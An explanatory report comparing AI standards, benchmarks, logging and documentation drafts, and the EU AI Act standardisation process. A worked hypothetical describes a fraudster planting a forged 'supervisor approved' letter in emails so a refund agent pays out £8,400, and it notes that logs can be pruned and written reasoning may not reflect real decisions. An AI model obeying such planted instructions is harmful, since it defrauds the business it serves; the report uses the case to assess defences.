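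AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat models on a published numerical scale. Version 1.0, from December 2024, sends a model about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and other language models judge the answers. The top grade, "excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers. Most of the lower grades are set relative to two reference models. For example, a model graded "good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference models.

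AILuminate shows that an organisation can publish a common threshold if it narrows the question enough. However, version 1.0 uses only single prompts, so it does not test against an attacker who adapts over a long conversation. It also measures only what a model writes, so an agent could receive an excellent grade and still send money to a thief.

More test standards are being developed. NIST lists ISO/IEC 42119, a series on AI testing with two parts on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. NIST considers test methods and metrics ready for standardisation, but says that test datasets and conformity assessment need more scientific work first. If that is right, committees may agree on how to run a test some time before they can agree on which data to use or how to decide whether a system passes.

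### Logs, transparency and documentation

Work on auditability is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, had reached its final draft by June 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still labelled it a final draft in December. National bodies voted on the earlier draft between November 2025 and February 2026. That draft, available as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, defines auditability as the capability to collect evidence about a system's operation and use, and to make it available for an audit.

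Under this draft, a company decides which events to log based on risk. These can include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and interventions by staff. The company must justify its criteria for choosing events and document what happens when the log runs out of storage.

This flexibility is sensible because, as the draft's introduction explains, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and logs cost money and can slow the system down. But it also means that two companies with similar products could both comply and keep very different records. The draft requires links between related events only if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible, and it recommends timestamps but doesn't require them.

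According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, logs must capture error codes, their severity, failed operations and recovery attempts, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can keep the records secure. These logs are a good basis for finding out why software broke, but they are less suited to investigating a system that ran without errors and did the wrong thing.

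A second European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* from May 2026, connects logging to the AI Act. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system was operating as the approved version and within its intended purpose, which is narrower than explaining an individual decision. If a possible harm is irreversible, the company must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

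The law gives the committee little guidance on what logs should contain. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) found that the Commission's request for a logging standard specifies no log content of its own. The request refers back to the Act, which leaves the details to the standard. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. For these systems, VDE notes, the Act requires a record of when each session began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An auditor could do much more with that list than with a general duty to record relevant events.

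IEEE 7001 (2021) defines transparency according to who needs the information, with levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A hospital's contract could require level 3 for accident investigators, and an assessor could check whether the product reaches it. The standard doesn't specify which level a hospital's product needs.

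Documentation templates cover a system's origins and testing. The best known is the model card, a short description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) provides a common taxonomy of the information such documents might contain, and NIST is drafting a text on documentation for standards bodies to take up. A model card can help an auditor find out how the developer tested a model, but it can't establish what the model later did for a particular customer.

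### What an auditor could reconstruct

If a company follows the ISO/IEC logging draft and keeps ordinary documentation, an auditor investigating one of its AI agents could expect roughly the following.

| The auditor's question | Could the records answer it? |
|---|---|
| When did an error occur, and in which component? | Usually |
| What did the user request, and what was the outcome? | Yes, if the company judged these events relevant |
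| Did a member of staff intervene? | Usually |
| How did the developer test the model before release? | Yes, as far as the documentation goes |
| Which outside document influenced the agent? | Only if the company chose to log it |
| Who approved this exact action? | Not reliably |
| Why did the model choose this action? | No, although its written reasoning may offer clues |
| Has someone removed entries from the log? | Not from the log alone |

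Other texts would close some of these gaps. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, requires audit logs of security-critical actions that an agent takes on its own initiative. *Agentic process evidence* quotes the standard as requiring each log to include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging every tool an agent uses and the parameters, the plans the agent rejected, and the influence of the information it retrieved. However, the reasoning that a model writes down may not be what produced its decision.

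Missing entries are harder to deal with. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the integrity of a log from its completeness. Someone can delete ten entries and sign the shortened log again, and the new signature will be valid. An auditor needs a separate record, such as a bank statement, to notice the deletion. The paper also holds that an approval must be tied to the details of an action, because permission to "issue a refund" doesn't show that anyone agreed to the amount or recipient. The paper derives its conditions from a formal model and reports no tests of the method on logs with known violations.

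Logs are harder to use when several agents work together. Most audit rules assume one application and one transaction, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). If one company's agent hands a task to another's, an auditor has to match records from different companies, whose clocks may differ, to find out who authorised the result. The Singapore Consensus assigns this job to whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents. That is reasonable, but coordination across companies would need a common format, and the ISO/IEC draft offers its information model only as an example.

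### Vehicles, and a private scheme for agents

Carmakers face more demanding standards. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous vehicles and requires a safety case for the whole product. The developer must address long lists of hazards, submit the case to independent assessment and keep checking the case's assumptions once vehicles are on the road. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate either. It is more demanding because the developer must defend its chosen threshold as part of the safety case for the entire vehicle, which an assessor can reject.

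Vehicle rules are also stricter about records. The UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, R155, and the standard ISO/SAE 21434 require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement for AI agents in power systems, robotics or communication networks. It predicts that the first requirement to span these fields will probably follow an accident, and that companies will then have to add traceability to systems already in use.

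AIUC-1 is a newer scheme written for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that emerged in 2025 and also arranges insurance for agents. The scheme covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Outside testers attack the agent and check how it uses its tools, and a company must repeat the tests while its certificate is valid. An AIUC-1 certificate is more relevant to a customer worried about agents than a certificate for a management system.

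The start-up has a commercial interest in wider use of the certificate, which helps it sell insurance. An insurer that bears losses also has a reason to want tests that find faults, because it pays when a certified agent fails. How much this incentive should count depends on who carries the loss. AIUC-1 also isn't a consensus standard, so its owner can update or weaken it much faster than ISO could.

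### A refund agent under three standards

An online retailer has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and refunds up to £100 without approval. A fraudster discovers that the agent pays whenever he attaches a forged courier's letter saying that a supervisor has already approved the refund. Over one weekend he sends 140 emails from different accounts, each asking for £60, and the agent pays out £8,400. The case is invented, but the trick is a typical example of planting instructions in a document that an agent reads. Suppose the retailer had followed ISO/IEC 42001 and the drafts of ISO/IEC 24029-3 and ISO/IEC 24970.

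Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer would have made someone responsible for the agent, assessed the risk of wrongful refunds and chosen controls. That process might well have produced the £100 limit, which kept the loss down. After the fraud, the retailer would have to find the cause and correct it. But the standard didn't require anyone to test the agent with a forged letter beforehand. If the risk assessment listed honest mistakes about amounts but overlooked fraud through attachments, an outside auditor might have spotted the omission, or might only have checked that the assessment was filled in, signed and up to date.

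The robustness draft would have required the retailer to run tests. Suppose it swapped some neighbouring letters in each of 2,000 genuine emails and found that 12 refund decisions changed. That is 0.6%, below the 1% threshold it had set, so the agent would have passed. This result is useful for honest customers who make typing errors, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle the forged letter, which is not a slight alteration of a genuine email. The gradient technique wouldn't have helped much either, because a retailer that rents its model from a developer usually can't see the gradients.

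The draft would have allowed the retailer to add forged attachments to its list of disturbances, but the retailer would have done so only if it had already thought of the trick. The draft also covers "reachability", which means checking whether a sequence of actions can bring an agent into a particular state, such as having paid a refund that nobody approved. That is the right question for this case, but the draft recommends statistical methods for it only when the range of possible outputs is small enough, and an agent that writes free text has an enormous range. The retailer could make the problem manageable by reducing each step to pay, refuse or refer to staff, but the check would then ignore whatever else the agent wrote.

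The logging draft would have helped most after the event. It includes requests and their outcomes among the events that trigger logging, so a sensible retailer would have recorded every refund, and an auditor could have found the 140 payments in minutes. But the retailer chooses which events to log based on risk. If it had judged refunds under £75 to be harmless, it might have tried to justify keeping only a daily total for them, which would not have shown the 140 payments individually. Even a full list of payments might not include the attachments. Without a separate record of approvals, the auditor would need to ask the supervisors whether any of them had agreed. The OWASP requirement could have settled that, since the field for the approver's identity would have been empty or wrong.

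The European logging draft would probably add little here. A customer-service agent like this is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. The draft also defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so the retailer's £8,400 loss would not normally qualify. If the agent had refused valid refunds to customers with foreign names, that could count as harm, and the draft would be much more relevant.

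AIUC-1 would have given the retailer a better chance of finding the trick before the fraudster did, because its testers try to make an agent misuse its tools. They might not have tried a forged courier's letter, though, if they made few attempts or weren't inventive enough.

### The texts compared

In the table, "developer sets it" means the text requires a threshold or a choice of events but gives no common figure. "Possible" means an outsider could assess conformity, whether or not an established certificate exists. Draft statuses are as of early December 2026.

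| Text | Issuer | Kind | Property covered | Testable threshold | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Management system | How an organisation manages AI | None for the AI system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | Guidance | Risk management | None | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO and IEC | Guidance | Effects on people and society | None | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC | Rules for certifiers | Competence of certifiers | None for the AI system | Used in accreditation |
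| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Voluntary guidance | Risk, including security | None | No |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | ISO and IEC | Process | Development and operation | None | Possible |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | ISO and IEC | Quality model | Robustness among other properties | None | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | ISO and IEC | Test method | Robustness, by proof | Developer sets it | Possible |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | ISO and IEC | Test method | Robustness, by sampling | Developer sets it | Not yet |
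| EN 18229-5 (no draft listed) | CEN-CENELEC | Standard for the AI Act | Robustness | Unknown | Not yet |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Security requirements | Resistance to attack | No common failure rate | Possible |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Benchmark | Harmful answers from chat models | Yes, five grades | Graded, not certified |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft) | ISO and IEC | Logging requirements | Auditability | Developer sets it | Not yet |
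| EN 18229-1 (draft) | CEN-CENELEC | Standard for the AI Act | Traceability | Partly; depends on the possible harm | Not yet |
| IEEE 7001 | IEEE | Transparency requirements | Transparency to five groups | Levels 0 to 5; no required level | Possible |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | ISO and IEC | Taxonomy | Documentation | None | No |
| AI Security Verification Standard | OWASP | Checklist | Security and logging | Yes-or-no checks | Possible |
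| UL 4600 | UL | Safety case | Safety of autonomous vehicles | Developer must defend its own | Possible |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Private scheme | Security, safety and reliability of agents | Outside tests; no common failure rate | Yes |

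## The case for formal consensus bodies

Most of the texts in that table come from formal standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and CEN-CENELEC. The case for having these bodies set AI standards is mainly about procedure, so it doesn't depend on the present texts being good enough. A start-up could write a better robustness test next month, but it would have to persuade its rivals, foreign governments and certification firms to accept it. The formal bodies have spent decades building ways to get that kind of acceptance.

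### Why supporters trust the committees

Suppose two developers disagree about how many attempts an attacker should get in a robustness test. At ISO and IEC, both can send experts, read the drafts and argue. The committee has to try to reconcile their positions, because ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity, so one company can't block a standard indefinitely.

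A national body that thinks a committee has broken the rules can appeal to the parent committee, and then to the organisation's governing boards. An individual company has no right to appeal, so it must first convince its national body to do so.

Trade law gives the formal bodies another advantage. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. A government that follows such standards for a purpose such as safety has a strong defense if a trading partner complains that its rules are a barrier to imports.

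The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count, so a newcomer could qualify in principle. But in a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges held that an international standards body must be open to at least all WTO members, and rejected a group that countries could join only by invitation. A consortium of five American AI companies would probably fail the same test.

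The formal bodies also have a system for checking compliance. When ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in 2023, accredited firms around the world were already auditing companies against ISO's standards for quality and information security, and they could add AI audits. A new standards organisation would have to find assessors and then convince customers in other countries to trust their certificates.

Peter Cihon made an early version of this case in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that international standards could spread good safety practices among AI researchers and help companies and countries trust one another when each might cut corners for fear of falling behind. He pointed to the record of existing standards bodies, including cybersecurity standards that had reached nearly 160 countries and environmental standards that firms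 had spent a good deal to meet. He expected other institutions to enforce the standards through laws and market pressure.

The cybersecurity figure shows that ISO can get a standard adopted almost everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence that the standard made computers more secure.

Cihon himself had reservations. In 2019, ISO's AI work focused mostly on market efficiency and the IEEE's mostly on ethics, so neither body seemed likely to produce safety standards for advanced research unless pushed. The leading AI laboratories were also largely missing from the committees, and he concluded that they should join. The first problem remains seven years later, since the main ISO/IEC standards still mostly address narrow systems.

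### From proposal to publication

An ISO or IEC standard normally goes through these stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or a committee proposes a project and explains why the world needs it | Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must agree, and four or five must supply experts |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | The group agrees to send it to the full committee |
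| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts respond | The committee's leaders judge that it has reached consensus |
| Enquiry | National bodies consult at home and vote on a complete draft | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text | The same majorities; the committee can skip this vote if it made no technical changes after the enquiry |
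| Publication | ISO or IEC publishes the standard | |

CEN-CENELEC works in a similar way. Its rules provide for a public enquiry, then a Formal Vote by its member national standards bodies, and then ratification. The national bodies run the enquiry, and anyone can comment. A 2025 presentation to the Council of the European Union included a request that those bodies make sure the comments they forward on AI reflect a national consensus. After ratification, every member must adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so one standard can replace more than 30 national ones.

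A harmonised standard also involves the European Commission, whose request names the legal requirements the standard should cover. Commission officials can attend the committee's meetings but don't vote or draft. After the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

The European Commission described its criteria for standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Among other things, a standard should be clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria are demanding for AI. The ISO draft on statistical robustness tests lets each developer choose its own threshold, and a European standard that did the same might well fail to meet them.

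### The AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act is the biggest test so far of whether formal bodies can produce AI standards that a law can use. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, which its *General FAQ* lists as risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

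The first deadline was April 2025. After the committee missed it, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The original timetable allowed only 23 months for ten areas, when an ordinary ISO/IEC standard takes about three years. The Commission also sent the request before legislators had finished the law. The final text of the Act came out in July 2024, which left the committee nine months to match its drafts to the wording.

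Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee closely, also attributes the delay to complex work and limited resources at the standards bodies. Smith adds that agreement was slow because JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no established state of the art.

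Only some of this counts against consensus bodies. Any other author would have faced the same gaps in the science, but a government agency could have published its best attempt without getting hundreds of people to agree first.

European standards also ran late before anyone asked for one on AI. Smith mentions medical devices, machinery and radio equipment, and says the revision of the cement standard EN 197-1 has been under way for more than a decade. Cement is probably the most damaging comparison, because nobody can blame that delay on a young, fast-moving science.

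Late standards cost companies money. Manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing themselves. Under the AI Act, makers of biometric systems must similarly use an outside assessor if no harmonised standard exists.

JTC 21 might have saved time by adopting existing international standards. The Commission considered this for quality management but decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because its overall objective and definition of "risk" differed from the Act's. This complicates the argument from trade law, because ISO/IEC 42001 had gone through the full international procedure and the Commission still rejected it for the main AI law of one of the world's largest markets. Trade rules allow such exceptions, but a developer that had hoped to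 follow one standard everywhere now has two to follow.

The Commission had about a dozen officials review all the European drafts in February 2025, two months before a deadline. They found basic problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

### The October 2025 shortcut

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards told JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

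The boards also shortened the procedure. If a draft did well enough in the enquiry, CEN-CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote. The committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing at once.

Many committee members were already unhappy with how the work was going. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees them as a genuine conflict between people who wanted standards in time for August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to apply, and others who wanted them to be technically sound and widely supported.

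The October measures in particular give experts an understandable reason to object. Someone who had spent three years on a draft could find that a handful of colleagues had rewritten it and that only final comments were welcome. Postponing comments is even harder to reconcile with consensus, which usually means that a committee deals with sustained objections before it publishes. If a tester noticed during the enquiry that a required test missed an obvious kind of attack, the committee could postpone the comment and publish the standard with the flawed test in it. Companies could then rely on that standard for legal protection until a second version replaced it.

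CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would still be open to everyone. One merit of the shortcut is that the published text is the same one national bodies considered in the enquiry. National bodies could also oppose the draft at that stage if they thought a flaw was serious enough.

The harm from the shortcut therefore depends on how quickly the second version arrives. If it takes a year, companies will use a few imperfect requirements until then. If it stalls as the cement standard did, the postponed comments will have practically no effect. Europe's experience gives little reason to expect a quick revision, particularly since the pressure to finish will ease once the first version can be cited.

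### The first standard to reach the Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to be published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and said "This standard changes everything," but the standard had no legal effect until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October 2026. The shortcut probably did little to speed up publication, because the draft was already within weeks of its public enquiry when the boards met in October 2025.

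EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to a regulator that thinks the provider's procedures are inadequate, whereas a provider that doesn't follow the standard may have to show that its procedures are good enough.

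Suppose a software firm sells a bank a system that screens loan applications, and the firm follows EN 18286. A regulator would presume that the firm has proper procedures for testing the system, but not that the system is robust, because Article 15 covers robustness. If the broker's trick with the split debt works, the firm can't defend itself by citing its compliance with EN 18286. The same applies to logs, which Article 12 covers.

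This limit is easy to miss because the standard touches on so many subjects. The consumer organisation ANEC, quoted in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), says that it addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard treats these as parts of a management system, but each also has its own article in the Act, and a provider still needs to show that it complies with those articles.

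EN 18286 is still useful. A small company that has never had a quality system can now use it to learn what to set up, and regulators in 27 countries have a common starting point. ANEC says its experts worked on the text from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, which supports the claim that people outside industry can influence a standard. But this first success came in quality management, where formal bodies already had the most experience. ISO has published quality-management standards since the 1980s.

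### Nine areas without a standard, and a later law

That left nine of the ten areas without a cited standard in early December 2026. In September, the Luxembourg government's list, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, still showed the texts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development. Some were fairly advanced. Slovenia's standards body had issued the CEN-CENELEC logging text as a draft in July, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows the same date for the cybersecurity draft. Work on robustness was much further behind.

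The Parliament's researchers noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet asked formal bodies for any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice. The Commission considers the code comparable to a harmonised standard as a practical tool, but following it doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity.

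In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and postpones its high-risk rules. One stated reason for the delay was that the standards weren't ready. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and biometrics | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
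| Safety components of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects after those dates too. If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring system that goes into service in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

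Supporters of formal standards could take some encouragement from this. Legislators thought the standards so important that they chose to postpone the law rather than apply it without them. But an unelected committee of volunteers and company employees also held up legal protections for 16 months by finishing late. The people who lost those protections, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, had no say in the committee's timetable.

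The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. As long as the Commission is reluctant to use this power, the standards bodies have little reason to fear being replaced.

### Industry dominance and secrecy

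Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the Ombudsman about the process in July 2025. It said that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies" and that the public could not find out who was writing the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

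The group's legal argument starts from two rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argued that people should therefore be able to find out who wrote the standards and how, as they can with other laws. The argument is stronger for AI than for cement, because a standard on hiring systems may affect who gets a job, and such decisions involve fundamental rights as well as engineering.

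Much of what the group says about secrecy is undisputed. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in its work. Its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal a speaker's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. Even the newsletter that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness created to inform outsiders carries a reminder that all ongoing projects are confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025).

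The Commission had a better answer on dominance. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. It also described the role of four organisations that the EU funds to represent other interests.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year, for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
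|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

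The questionnaire would be more convincing if outsiders could check its results. CEN-CENELEC keeps them on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission holds no official statistics. The "independent" category is a particular problem because it could include consultants with AI companies as clients, and the complaint had asked for that information.

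A headcount also doesn't measure influence. An employee paid to work on standards full time can draft text, attend every meeting and answer hundreds of comments, while a volunteer from a charity may get to one meeting in four. The Commission acknowledges that the four funded organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and the need to follow the work country by country.

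The Commission's other defence was that industry should have a central role, since companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, it would have to exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. That is a good reason to reject those rules, because few people outside the companies understand the newest models. It doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because disclosing an expert's employer doesn't reduce the knowledge she can contribute.

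The Commission said it had to refuse access to preparatory material because releasing it would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Standards bodies earn money from selling finished standards, so free drafts could plausibly reduce their sales. It is harder to see how releasing a list of participants or the minutes of a meeting would reduce them.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that important questions remained about public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's membership. She noted that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in releasing finished harmonised standards, but hadn't decided whether the same was true of documents from the drafting process.

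The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, was working to involve civil society, and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

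The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no authority over CEN-CENELEC, a private organisation, so her decision clears only the Commission's supervision of the process. It gives both sides some support, but it doesn't establish whether large companies dominate the drafting. Nobody outside the committee can work that out without published affiliations.

Publishing committee members' names and affiliations looks like the easiest improvement the formal bodies could make. Their main claim to authority is that everyone had a fair chance to take part, which the public currently has to take on trust. Publication might put off a few experts, and it would not lower the cost of attending. But if the committee is as balanced as the questionnaire suggests, CEN-CENELEC has good reason to publish the names.

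### The Commission's plan for faster standards

In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole European standards system. It wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four, according to the Romanian news agency Prompt Media (2026). Standards it requests would have clearer deadlines, and companies could use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard was finished. In urgent or highly specialised cases, other standards organisations could contribute to the technical work.

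Four years would still be slow for AI. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation, which beats the target, but it came 18 months after the original deadline. If all ten AI standards had taken four years from the Commission's request, they would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk rules were first due to apply.

Using intermediate results would probably make more difference. A company that builds hiring systems could start following a draft logging standard with some confidence that regulators would accept it. But the company would get legal protection from a text that hadn't completed the consensus procedure, which was also the problem with the October 2025 shortcut. The more often the EU does this, the less it can rely on that procedure to justify the result.

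Letting other organisations write harmonised standards would be a larger change, because only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can do so now. A specialist group that had already developed a good test for AI agents might be able to contribute it directly. The competition might also give the formal bodies a stronger reason to finish on time.

The proposal also responds to some of the complaints about openness. It would strengthen the duty to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add requirements on transparency and accountability. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider it, so it will probably come too late to help with most of the nine missing areas before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

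## The case for drafts and test methods from a public measurement agency

A standards committee can choose between existing tests, but it seldom has the staff or equipment to develop new ones. Supporters of public measurement agencies want a body such as NIST to do that work first. Its scientists would develop test methods, collect comments from people who would never join a committee, and give formal standards bodies a nearly finished text. The agency wouldn't need power to enforce the result. NIST's facial recognition tests already work without enforcement, since buyers decide for themselves how much accuracy they need.

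AI agents lack even basic methods of measurement. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, explains in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that earlier methods looked only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that test and still make a bad mistake, for example by sending the traveller's passport details to the wrong website. Someone has to work out how to score the steps before a committee can standardise the scoring. A company that developed the scoring alone might choose a method that favoured its own agents.

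### How NIST writes a Zero Draft

NIST launched its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025. A zero draft is a text that NIST makes as thorough as it can before a standards body takes it up. According to NIST, people kept asking for AI standards to be written faster and by a much wider range of experts, which is hard to do at the same time.

The documentation draft, the first in the project, shows how the process works.

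| Step | What happened, or should happen |
|---|---|
| Topic choice | NIST offered four topics and, after comments, chose two: documentation and testing |
| Outline | Published on 12 September 2025, with comments until 17 October |
| Public draft | Published on 30 July 2026, with comments until 16 September |
| Revision | NIST revises the text in light of the comments |
| Submission | NIST sends it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42 |

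Taking part in NIST's drafting process is much easier than joining a committee, because anyone can comment by email. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists listening sessions hosted by outside organisations. The drafts are free to read and the comments go on the public record, whereas CEN-CENELEC keeps its working documents confidential. But the comments don't amount to consensus, since NIST decides which to accept and describes the result as its own proposal.

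The public draft came out almost 17 months after the project began. If SC 42 accepted the proposal at the start of 2027 and took the usual three years, the standard would appear in early 2030, nearly five years after NIST started. A mature text should shorten the drafting stage, but the national bodies would still have to comment and vote, and they could rewrite it. NIST expects to be one of many contributors by then and doesn't plan to maintain the document itself. The project is a pilot that hasn't produced a standard yet, so nobody knows how much time it saves. Developers could benefit sooner, because they can try the templates now.

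### What the documentation templates contain

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight main fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the identity field is required, and it must contain enough information for a reader to tell which model the document describes.

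The templates are this loose because they have to suit every kind of model. Anyone can write a stricter version, called a profile, for a particular industry or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field required, but it can't relax the basic template. The draft includes a default profile for models, with several fields that an auditor would want to see.

| The auditor's question | Field in the default profile | Must the developer fill it in? |
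|---|---|---|
| Which model is this? | Identifying descriptors | Yes |
| How did the developer test it? | Evaluation methodology | Recommended |
| How did it cope with attacks and unusual conditions? | Robustness metrics and results | Optional |
| How uncertain are the results? | Evaluation reliability | Optional |
| Did outsiders test it, and what access did they have? | Third-party evaluation | Optional |
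| What has gone wrong in use? | Incident reports | Recommended if the model was already in use |
| What has the developer changed since release? | Change log | Optional |

If developers filled in these fields, an auditor could compare two models without searching through two differently organised reports. She could also see whether an outside tester had full access to the model or only sent it questions, which greatly affects how much she can rely on a clean result. She might also learn from the change log that the developer had altered the model after the tests.

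However, a developer could leave out its test results and still truthfully claim to follow the default profile, because a missing recommended field doesn't invalidate the claim. The draft says that a certification scheme can make recommended fields compulsory. A bank could go further and use NIST's structure to write a profile that requires robustness results, the number of attempts per attack and an upper bound on the failure rate. It could then use its leverage over suppliers to require them to follow that profile.

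The draft also doesn't cover AI systems as a whole. It counts only the architecture and parameters as the model, so it excludes the separate filters that check a chatbot's answers. For the retailer whose refund agent accepted a forged courier's letter, the templates would describe the underlying model but not the agent's payment tool, its £100 limit or how it checked approvals, which an auditor would ask about first.

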